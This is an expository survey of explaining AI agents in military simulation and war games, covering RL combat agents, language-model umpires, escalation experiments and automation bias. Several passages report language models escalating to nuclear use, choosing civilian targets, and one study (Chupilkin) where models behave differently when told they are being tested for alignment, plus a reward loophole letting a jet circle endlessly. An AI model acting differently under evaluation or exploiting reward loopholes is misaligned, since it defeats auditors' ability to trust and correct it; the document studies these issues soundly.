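Full Spectrum Command could tell a captain that the platoon had to secure the perimeter before the assault, but it could not explain why, because its task library contained the steps and their order without the reasons. In *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues describe the same problem when they connected a newer explanation system to this game and to OneSAF, another Army simulator. In OneSAF, a fire team threw a grenade into a room before entering. The software did not record that the grenade was meant to suppress enemy fire, so the explanation system could neither give the reason nor suggest another way to suppress it.

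Early versions of the game also explained what squads and fire teams were doing. The developers removed those answers, partly to keep captains focused on platoons and partly because the answers exposed behaviour that broke Army doctrine. Experts had disagreed about how to interpret the doctrine, and the developers had been short of time. According to van Lent and colleagues, nobody could see the deviations just by watching the soldiers. Removing the answers spared captains a confusing lesson, but it did not correct the behaviour, and instructors lost a way to notice it.

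Gomboc and colleagues found that the log left out the captain's plan and recorded a soldier's position only when something happened, such as a shot. The groups inside the program often did not match real Army units. In one extract, the program created a task and updated it four times within two thousandths of a second. A literal account would describe a soldier who kept changing his mind, although the program was only filling in the details of one order.

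The captain could also question only friendly soldiers. The review showed the enemy's plan, but nobody could ask an insurgent why he had held his fire. An instructor playing the enemy would explain that kind of decision.

The Army's evaluation doesn't show whether the explanations helped. Christ and Beal (2004), in *Training Effectiveness Evaluation of the Full Spectrum Command Game*, studied 54 officers, half of whom played the game alongside their normal course. Mistakes in the procedure spoiled the comparison of the two groups' decisions. Of those who played, 60% thought the game had high training value and 18% thought it had little or none, but the reported results don't cover the explanations.

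### Debrief and the altered facts

An earlier system, Debrief, could answer some "why" questions because it experimented on the decision. It explained the actions of TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot that also followed hand-written rules. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, gives the example of a pilot who meets an unknown aircraft and starts using weapons against it. When a user asked why, Debrief worked as follows:

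1. It reconstructed the situation in which the pilot made the decision.
2. It re-ran the decision with the pilot's software disconnected from the simulator, to check that the result was the same.
3. It removed one fact and ran the decision again. If the result changed, that fact had mattered.
4. It repeated this for other facts and recorded what the pilot would have done instead.

Explaining this decision took seven re-runs with altered facts. Two established that the other aircraft mattered, and five identified which facts about it mattered. These included that the aircraft was hostile, the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and the pilot had already chosen an approach path. If circumstances had been slightly different, the pilot would have flown closer first. The user could then ask why the pilot believed the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and learn that a friendly surveillance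 aircraft had confirmed the identification.

Debrief reported how the pilot's own rules responded, so it didn't need a stand-in like LIME's, which might be unfaithful to the original. Core and colleagues describe a fault that such questions could uncover, in which a simulated rifleman never checks the rules of engagement. An observer may have to watch many battles before seeing him fire at someone he shouldn't. Asking him why he took a single lawful shot would reveal the problem, because his reasons wouldn't include the rules.

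Debrief had trouble when a decision depended on something being absent. If the simulated pilot attacked because no friendly aircraft was nearby, there might be no stored fact to remove. Johnson addressed this by storing a value such as "unknown" wherever information was missing. Removing facts one at a time can also miss a reason when either of two facts would have been enough, because the decision stays the same whichever one is removed. US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief found it extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. Their comments guided Debrief's development, but Johnson did not measure whether using it helped them find more faults in that behaviour.

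### Agents that learn from reward

Nobody writes the tactics of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions in a simulator, receives points called rewards, and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to more points. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard terms. A state $s$ is the information the agent has at one moment, and a policy is a rule that gives an action $a$ for every state. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. A common method, Q-learning, corrects its estimate of this value after every step:

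$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received and $s'$ is the state it has reached. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose a jet's estimate for turning left is 10. It turns left, earns 2 points and reaches a state whose best action is worth 20. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the value calculated from this experience is 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 10 to 20, to 11.

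In a simulation with many possible states, a neural network estimates these values. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (Kar, Dey and colleagues, 2025) describes a fighter jet agent whose network has about 137,000 adjustable numbers. None of them corresponds to an instruction such as "secure the perimeter", so the agent is a black box even to the people who trained it.

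### A table of rewards for a manoeuvre

Kar and colleagues trained a simulated jet to fly over a flat map and shoot a target while dealing with an enemy jet. At each step, the jet receives 13 numbers, such as its speed and its distance from the target, and takes one of six actions: hold course, turn left, turn right, speed up, slow down or shoot. It gains 10 points for each unit of distance it closes and loses 25 for each unit it adds. It also gains 200 points for hitting the target and loses 1,000 for failing the mission. After training, the jet succeeded in 825 of 1,000 test episodes.

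To explain the jet's choices, the researchers compared the reward for each action it took with the rewards it would have received for the other five, and averaged the results over the 1,000 episodes. When the jet fired, it earned more on average than it would have from any other action. Slowing down scored poorly, which the researchers attribute to the risk of being an easy target.

These averages describe how the jet generally behaves. To understand one manoeuvre, a pilot needs a table for that moment. In the example below, the target is ahead and to the left, and the enemy is visible on the same side. The rewards follow Kar and colleagues' formula and discount factor of 0.99, but the values of the next position are invented.

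| Action | Distance from target | Reward now | Value of next position | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 2 units less | 19.9 | 50 | 69.4 |
| Hold course | 1 unit less | 9.9 | 120 | 128.7 |
| Turn right | 1 unit more | −25.1 | 90 | 64.0 |

The jet holds course, even though turning left has a higher immediate reward, because the network predicts that a left turn would lead to lower rewards later. The table doesn't show what would go wrong. Reward decomposition, one of the methods in Saulières's survey, estimates each part of the reward separately, so it could show that the difference came from the danger of enemy fire.

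An action value is the network's estimate and may be wrong. Anyone with the simulator can check it by returning to the same moment, making the agent turn left, for example, and seeing what happens. Courts and hospitals cannot rerun a case this way. A court, for example, cannot both release and detain the same defendant to compare the results.

### One learned part in a readable controller

Trained agents are starting to appear in the tools that armed forces use. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj and Schneider (2025) connected trained fighter agents to VR-Forces, a widely used defence simulator, so that people could fight against or alongside them.

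*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) describes a simulated pilot whose decision rules remain mostly readable. The Brazilian team started with a behaviour tree, a branching chart of hand-written rules that selects what an aircraft should do next, and replaced only the branch for engaging the enemy with a learned policy. They kept the rules for avoiding collisions, reacting to threats, flying in formation and returning to base. If an aircraft turns away from a fight, a reviewer can see whether a written rule or the learned policy caused the turn. The learned policy itself is as opaque as any other neural network.

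The choice of reward explains some of what these agents do. In informal tests, agents that earned points for their own position chased separate goals and left their formation exposed. Dantas and colleagues then rewarded the whole team when its aircraft pointed at opponents that were facing away. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training, although nobody had programmed the agents to cooperate.

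### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The term came from van Lent and colleagues' work on Full Spectrum Command. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) listed what users should be able to ask a system: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. Full Spectrum Command's five questions covered none of these.

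DARPA's programme funded work on models that are easier to explain, ways of presenting explanations, and the psychology of effective explanations. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the aim is to create systems that users can understand and "appropriately trust", which includes distrusting a system when it is likely to be wrong.

In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and they improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. An explanation that took too much effort to read could make performance worse.

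### Testing explanations of agents on people

Research on explaining trained agents has often skipped such tests. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) criticise the field for routinely evaluating explanations without people, or asking people only how confident they feel.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

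| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The reward forecasts helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose, because only that agent's forecasts were negative. For the other three goals, people who saw the forecasts did little better than guessing. Among people who saw saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People were often overconfident, and those who said they understood an explanation well were no more accurate than the rest. An officer's claim that an explanation was clear is therefore weak evidence that the officer understood the agent.

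A smaller test was more encouraging. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) asked eight people with long experience of strategy games to predict what would happen next in a simple one. Some questions came with a graph of how the numbers of units affected one another. For example, more barracks led to more archers, and more archers led to fewer heavy enemy units. Participants got all eight of these questions right. On questions where they instead had SHAP values and could look back at earlier moves, they got four of eight right.

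Zhang and colleagues call this study exploratory, and eight answers in each condition are too few for firm conclusions. The graph also only approximates the agent. In a smaller version of the game, the method predicted 86% of the agent's actions, compared with 80% for a decision tree. It counts units without recording where they are, which would be a serious omission in a real battle.

Both tests used games much simpler than a military simulator. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have tried counterfactual explanations of trained agents only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. *BXRL* (2026) says it is an open question whether explaining an agent's habits improves people's decisions in safety-critical work.

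A better procedure for judging an AI system may help people as much as a better explanation. Researchers have adapted the Army's after-action review into such a procedure, and *How Far Are We?* (2023) cites evidence that users who follow it find significantly more faults.

### What a review has to establish

A captain whose simulated attack has failed first needs to know how the orders led to the soldiers' behaviour. The simulator should record which order each action served, or that the action was a reflex, and the purpose of each step. Developers have to build this in from the start, because an explanation produced later can't recover a purpose the simulator didn't record.

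The captain also needs to know what would have happened with a different order. An instructor can restore the battle to the moment of the decision, change one order and run it many times with different random numbers. One run with each order would prove very little, but if the attack succeeds in 120 of 200 runs with the original order and 150 of 200 with the new one, the difference is unlikely to be luck.

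Neither the chain nor the re-runs show whether a winning tactic would work outside the simulator. In Kar and colleagues' simulation, a move that would take the jet off the map has no effect, so a jet at the edge can stop in mid-air. The reward also has a loophole. If a jet could circle near the target with the enemy in sight and avoid being shot, it would earn 2.9 points a step, or 5,800 over the 2,000 steps allowed. Even after the 1,000-point penalty for failure, that is far more than the 200 points for hitting the target, which ends the episode. The trained jet usually hit the target, so it had not settled on circling. If it had, a table of action values would have faithfully shown that the jet had learned to rate endless circling as the best choice.

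An agent can also learn the weaknesses of one opponent. Dantas and colleagues warn that their agents may have adapted too closely to enemies that follow fixed rules. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017) reports finding no program that was good enough to study and free of such limitations, for example relying on a strategy that beat other programs but not people. Participants instead watched a human player whom the researchers described as an AI. Most believed it, and one decided that the player "must have been programmed to spam". People who watch a recording can easily invent a convincing explanation, so an expert's approval of a replay is not enough.

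Developers can test for these flaws by removing the rule about the edge of the map, varying the accuracy of the weapons, or replacing the scripted enemy with a person. If an agent wins 90% of its battles against the scripted enemy but only 30% against experienced pilots, its tactics depend on the script. Planners who use a simulation to choose a real operation need these tests more than trainees do, because an instructor can correct a trainee's bad lesson during the review.

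## Language models in war games

In a war game, teams make decisions in an invented conflict, and umpires determine the outcome of each one, which is called adjudication. Armed forces use the results to test plans and to choose which aircraft, ships and units to buy. A large game used to take the US Air Force six months to a year to prepare and produced a single result. *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming* (Heckmann, 2026) quotes Thomas Lawhead, an Air Force official, calling this a "'Monte Carlo' of one". A Monte Carlo study normally runs a simulation thousands of times to see how much the results vary.

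Language models can speed up war games by doing four jobs that people used to do, and a different kind of error can go unnoticed in each.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a side | A briefing and the current situation | A decision for the enemy (Red) or one's own side (Blue) | A habit of the model looks like enemy strategy |
| Proposing courses of action | A commander's goal and the available forces | Several plans | The best plan never appears |
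| Translating orders | An order in plain English | Instructions for a simulator | The simulator correctly runs the wrong order |
| Adjudication | A player's move and the case for it | Success or failure | The same umpire might have ruled differently on another run |

### GenWar and the simulator underneath

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does research for the US government, built GenWar Sim on AFSIM, a simulator that American defence analysts use to model weapons and battles. An analyst used to write down how each side's forces should behave, code this into AFSIM and study the output. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes a test in which a language model took over the analyst's part. The scenario had two Blue players and one Red, and a person or a language model could play any of them.

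A turn in GenWar Sim works roughly like this:

1. The player describes a move in plain English, or asks the language model for options and picks one.
2. The language model turns the move into instructions that AFSIM can run.
3. AFSIM calculates the physical result, such as whether a missile reaches its target.
4. The player reads the result and can go back and try something else.

The whole cycle takes about a minute, according to AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, although APL's staff say traditional studies lasting months go into much more detail.

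The physics-based part is easier to check than the language model. An engineer can look up a radar's range in AFSIM and dispute it, but has no such way to check why a language model preferred one plan to another. Errors in translating a player's orders are a particular risk because they look like simulation results. Suppose a player orders tankers to wait "near" a strait and the language model places them 300 km away. If the fighters then run out of fuel, AFSIM has calculated correctly, but from an order the player didn't give. Showing the player the translated order before the run would catch the mistake without any explanation of the language model.

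APL's other tool, GenWar TTX, uses language models as advisers and enemy leaders in discussion-based exercises. Kevin Mather, who leads the work, told AFCEA that the "much harder question" is how well such models can replicate an adversary. NextGen Defense reports that APL is adapting its tools for classified networks, where they can use secret data about enemies. This data should improve the simulated equipment, but it may contain little about how a foreign leader would decide.

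APL is also working on software that infers what a player is trying to do and why, borrowing from a project on AI co-pilots. If the player is a language model, the inference would be a post-hoc explanation and could be as unfaithful as any other.

### WarMatrix and the GE 26 game

The US Air Force first used its own system, WarMatrix, operationally in GE 26, a two-week game in Virginia that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 people took part and played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of simulated war. The results went to the Secretary of the Air Force and the Chief of Staff to inform decisions about future forces, according to the Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*.

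WarMatrix also relies on AFSIM, which generates the outcome of every engagement, according to the U.S. Air Force slides *Department of the Air Force AI Strategy Fast Follow-Project WarMatrix*. The language-model component, MAGE, appears to handle research, planning and analysis, while another component uses game theory and reinforcement learning to generate courses of action. In this design, the language model can influence which engagements take place without deciding who wins them.

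The Air Force has described the umpires' role in two ways. In January 2026 Lawhead said that WarMatrix could adjudicate games "instead of humans doing it". The announcement after GE 26 said that human judgement remained central to adjudication. Both statements can be true if AFSIM determines the results of engagements and people decide everything else, but this leaves open whether an experienced umpire can overrule AFSIM when he or she thinks it is wrong.

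The Air Force also says that WarMatrix provides transparency and auditability. These claims rest on the system's records of events, decisions, evidence and analytical outputs. The announcement cites no outside test. With a good log, a reviewer who wants to know why Blue lost a squadron can find the order, check the inputs to AFSIM and run the engagement again. Full Spectrum Command's log, by contrast, left out the captain's plan. But a log of MAGE's advice would show only what it recommended, not why, and would omit any plan it failed to suggest.

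A log also cannot show whether the numbers it records are right. Suppose Blue fires two missiles at each of ten ships. If each missile has a 50% chance of hitting, Blue will hit 7.5 ships on average. If the chance is 30%, the average is 5.1. The Air Force has asked industry for software that can run as many as 10,000 simulations for every decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*. A planner could use that many runs to estimate either average very precisely, but still would not know which hit rate is right.

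### A language model as umpire

AFSIM can calculate whether a missile hits a ship, but not whether a blockade persuades a government to negotiate. Human umpires have traditionally settled such questions, from a rulebook or by their own judgement. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested what happens when a language model settles them instead.

Epstein used 378 player actions from nine runs of an exercise about an AI security incident. Players stated their odds of success, the umpire turned the odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. If an umpire raises the target from 11 to 13, rolls of 11 and 12 become failures. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and had the same language model rule on the actions twice as umpire, so any change in outcome came from the umpire.

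| Method | Who sets the target | Outcomes that changed on a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook | None, because the rule is fixed |
| Semi-rigid | A language model adjusts the rulebook's number | 3–6% |
| Free | A language model alone | 14–16% |

A commander who reads only the overall success rate can miss these changes. A panel of four language models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. One of the exercise's published findings depended on only 15 rulings, and most of the AI umpires changed how often that finding appeared.

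Epstein points out that consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a rulebook can be wrong in the same way every time. But a planner can read the rulebook and dispute its rules. If the language model starts from the rulebook's number and records a reason for each departure, the planner keeps most of that benefit, and the model can still adjust for situations the rules don't cover.

### Experiments on escalation

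Early experiments tested whether language models are too aggressive when they play a side. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, putting each in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and that a few games ended in nuclear use. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many choices, but could be more aggressive and were sensitive to changes in the scenario. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

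In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

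At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of deadlines and storylines.

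Some of this behaviour may come from the briefings. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable, so a model that boasted of its unpredictability may have been playing that role. In another game, Claude justified pressing its advantage by citing the scenario's line "this opportunity may not come again". A planner who read only the list of moves would see a reckless model and miss that it may have been partly following instructions in the briefing.

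The rules of the game can also cause an outcome that looks like a player's choice. Payne's software occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a lesser step, which an accident then escalated. Payne writes in a footnote that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war in a game where, according to the main text, it chose a limited nuclear campaign. Reviewers will easily make the same mistake unless the record shows each decision separately from any change the rules made to it.

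The models also produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, but written reasoning can leave out what influenced a decision, so it can't show how much the briefings mattered. Changing the game is a better test. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear powers. Both sides avoided war in the first version, and again in the second, when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were launched only in the third version, when Red was explicitly told to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

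League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. Others blame training texts full of Cold War strategy. League and Dawson played each version only a few times, and they admit they can't tell which explanation is right. If a game led to nuclear use 40% of the time, three runs would all avoid it about one time in five. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's picked from a menu, so the two studies differ in at least two ways.

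### Consistency and the laws of war

Jensen and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, turned them into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and the wording, and gave each prompt to eight models five times. They also shuffled the order of the answer options, because an option's position in the list can affect a model's choice. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. A staff officer who asks such a question once may therefore get advice that would change if they asked the same model again.

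Averages over many runs do show stable differences. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for one model to 23% for another. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when they were advising North Korea, even though the situations were otherwise identical. This might reflect sound strategic judgement about a weaker state or a stereotype from the training data, but the experiment can't show which.

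Models that propose military action also have to respect the laws of war. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 crisis simulations with three older models, and all three sometimes chose civilian targets. The Llama model did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and the Gemini model 0.90 times. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Four of the results were:

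| Model | Complied with the law | Mentioned the relevant legal limits | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 78.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, small enough for a laptop | 31.0% | 25.4% | 1.5% |

Models that mentioned the legal limits more often also complied more often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because a model failed to notice a limit, such as a hospital's protected status. A planner can use this finding by checking whether a proposed plan mentions the hospital.

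The scores call for some caution. Three of the nine language models tested also marked the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers, so each had one of three votes on its own legal compliance. A score also applies only to the exact version tested. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to run on weaker hardware, its compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%.

The three commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any based on wars in the former Soviet Union, which were just as violent. In a war game, such a refusal could look like a decision to hold back.

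### Measuring a model's priorities from outside

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a method that explains a model's decisions without access to its inner workings or written reasoning. In each prompt, Chupilkin asked the model to imagine leading a country that was considering a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. In the scenario, analysts had rated five factors as low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. The model then rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100.

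Five factors with two levels each give $2^5=32$ scenarios. Chupilkin put all 32 to 20 models, ten times each, and fitted a regression to the scores:

$$\text{score}=b_0+b_1S+b_2D+b_3C+b_4M+b_5E$$

Each letter stands for one factor and equals 1 if the factor is high and 0 if it is low. Because every combination appears equally often, each weight is the difference between two averages. If a model's average score is 40 in the 16 scenarios with a high probability of success and 10 in the other 16, then $b_1$ is 30. This method resembles LIME, but it describes the model's behaviour across all 32 scenarios instead of around a single case.

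Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. The average willingness to start the war fell from 20.72 to 7.29. Willingness fell for all 20 models, by 5 to 27 points.

The weights changed too. Scores under the added sentence were bunched near zero, which shrank every weight, so Chupilkin rescaled each model's scores by their standard deviation. The table shows how many standard deviations the score changes when each factor goes from low to high.

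| Factor | Original prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

Under the original prompt, the probability of success had the largest weight for 17 models, and civilian victims had the largest weight for the other three. With the added sentence, civilian victims had the largest weight for 12 models and success for eight. Nine models switched from success to civilian victims, and none switched the other way.

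The sentence made little difference to the average weight the models gave civilian victims, and that difference is small enough to be chance. Civilian victims moved to the top mainly because the models gave less weight to the reasons for going to war. They also gave less weight to military victims and economic cost.

Both sets of weights can be faithful, since each describes what the models did with a particular prompt. An explanation of a language model's decision applies to the model and the prompt together. Suppose an auditor tells a model that it is undergoing a safety test, finds that it gives the most weight to civilian victims, and approves it for planning. Staff who then use the model without telling it that it is being tested may get plans driven by the probability of success. A war game's prompt also contains a role, an objective and often a deadline, any of which might change the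 weights. Leaving the announcement out of the audit may not solve the problem, because models can sometimes recognise a test without being told.

Chupilkin tested only one very direct sentence, and "high" civilian victims could mean a hundred people or a million. The formula also adds up the effect of each factor separately, so it would not show that a model accepts civilian deaths only when success is likely. An analyst could look for such combinations in the same 32 scenarios. The method takes only 320 questions per model for each prompt, so a planning staff could repeat it with its own prompts.

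### Whether military AI needs explaining

Official policy favours explanation. In 2020 the US Defense Department adopted the principle that its personnel should have an appropriate understanding of its AI, and that the methods behind it should be transparent and auditable. NATO included "explainability and traceability" in its principles for military AI in 2021. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

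The philosopher Nathan Wood argued in 2024 that such policies expect too much of explanations. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and most of those that do use simple systems that are easy to explain. For the few that are black boxes, Wood thinks explanations mainly help designers and engineers find faults. Operators need to know how a weapon behaves and when it fails, which they learn by training with it. He therefore considers good teamwork between people and machines more important than explainability.

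Wood's argument is convincing for missile defence crews, who may have only seconds to act and can rely on years of test firings. It is weaker for war games, because a planner deciding what aircraft the country will need in ten years has time to read an explanation but no test firings to rely on. Planners also have to find out whether a surprising result comes from a fault in the game, and Wood thinks explanations are useful for that kind of work.

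People who work on war games worry about this. Epstein cites a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, which contrasted valid games with those that only look valid and so mislead whoever acts on them. Bob Chalmers, the technical lead for APL's project, said explainability would be critical for commanders to have appropriate confidence in an AI's suggestions. If the Air Force bought more of one aircraft because a language model's habit skewed a game like GE 26, the mistake could cost billions and might go unnoticed until a war.

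Wood's emphasis on behaviour is still useful here. An analyst learns more from finding that Red attacks in nine games out of ten, and stops if one sentence in its briefing changes, than from a fluent account of why Red attacked on the third day.

### Telling a finding from a habit

Planners first need a record of the game's assumptions. For the simulator, this means the physical inputs, such as hit rates and radar ranges, and their sources. For the language model, it means the exact version, the full prompt and every translated order. Epstein also proposes publishing a short statement for each exercise that covers how rulings were made, how often the umpire's rulings contradicted each other and how many rulings each conclusion rests on.

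They also need repeated runs with deliberate changes. If Red keeps using nuclear weapons, several explanations would have nothing to do with war.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The option's position in a list | Shuffle the options, as Jensen and colleagues did |
| A menu that leaves out what the model would prefer | Let players write their own moves |
| An explicit objective in the briefing | Compare games with and without it, as League and Dawson did |
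| A deadline | Play the same storyline with and without one |
| One developer's training | Give Red to a different company's model |
| A habit that all language models share | Have people play the same game |

Varying several of these together is best. To settle the question League and Dawson left open, a team could play with and without an explicit objective, with a menu and with free moves, and with three different models. That makes 12 versions, or 360 games if each is played 30 times. No staff could do this with human players, but Johns Hopkins APL (2025) expects its tools to run hundreds of games in days.

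Changing the model matters most when AI plays both sides. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's analysis division, said on 30 November 2026 that it planned to use the same AI tools for Blue and Red (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). If the same language model plans for both, Blue may predict Red's moves unusually well because both sides tend to plan in the same way. Niewood said that real adversaries "may think differently than we do", and the Air Force hopes to build personas of individual commanders. Lamparth and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that this will work, because the models they tested failed to capture meaningful differences between people.

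Agreement between models from different companies is better evidence, but they have all learned from many of the same books about strategy. Games with human players can reveal a habit that language models share. Analysts could use even a few of these games to check the results of hundreds of automated ones. Human players are also an imperfect standard for nuclear war, since none of them has fought one.

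## How judges, doctors and soldiers react to explanations

Even a faithful explanation doesn't help if the person who receives it ignores it, misreads it or finds it too convincing. People make mistakes with advice from machines by following it either more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or less (algorithm aversion).

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor orders antibiotics because of a false sepsis alert. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a nurse stops looking for sepsis because no alert has appeared.

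Algorithm aversion can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### Acceptance and accuracy

Both definitions depend on how accurate the advice is, so you can't identify either mistake from behaviour alone. For example, a doctor who ignores a useless model is right to do so. An explanation works if it helps people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but many studies measure only whether people accept more advice or say they trust it more.

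Suppose an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80 of them. Three groups of people get the same advice with different explanations.

| | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | All advice accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 8 | 68 | 72 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |
| Explanation that makes errors convincing | 60 | 16 | 76 | 64 |

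Both explanations raise the number of cases in which people accept the advice from 68 to 76, but the one that exposes errors adds 16 right decisions and the other removes 8. Someone who accepted all the advice would be right 80 times, and only the group given the explanation that exposes errors does better than that.

Average accuracy can mislead too. Let $p$ be the share of advice that is correct, $a$ the share of correct advice that people accept, and $b$ the share of wrong advice they accept. Then

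$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b)$$

Suppose an AI's advice is right with probability $p$, and people follow it at rate $a$ when it is right and $b$ when it is wrong. An explanation that is merely persuasive, raising both $a$ and $b$ by $d$, changes accuracy by $(2p-1)d$. With $p=0.8$ and $d=0.1$, accuracy rises by six percentage points, although people have become no better at spotting errors. An experiment in which the AI is usually right can therefore make such an explanation look helpful. To avoid this, researchers have to include wrong advice and report $a$ and $b$ separately.

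### Risk scores in Virginia's courts

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in felony sentencing in the early 2000s. The scores affected the recommended sentence, which judges were free to ignore. If a nonviolent offender scored below a cutoff, the recommendation was a sentence without jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended range.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants who scored just below a cutoff with those just above it. These defendants are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff must come mainly from the algorithm's recommendation. Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff got sentences 34% longer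 than those just below it.

The scores clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders the tool recommended for diversion received it. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. Prison and jail terms shifted from low-scoring to high-scoring offenders while the total stayed about the same, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

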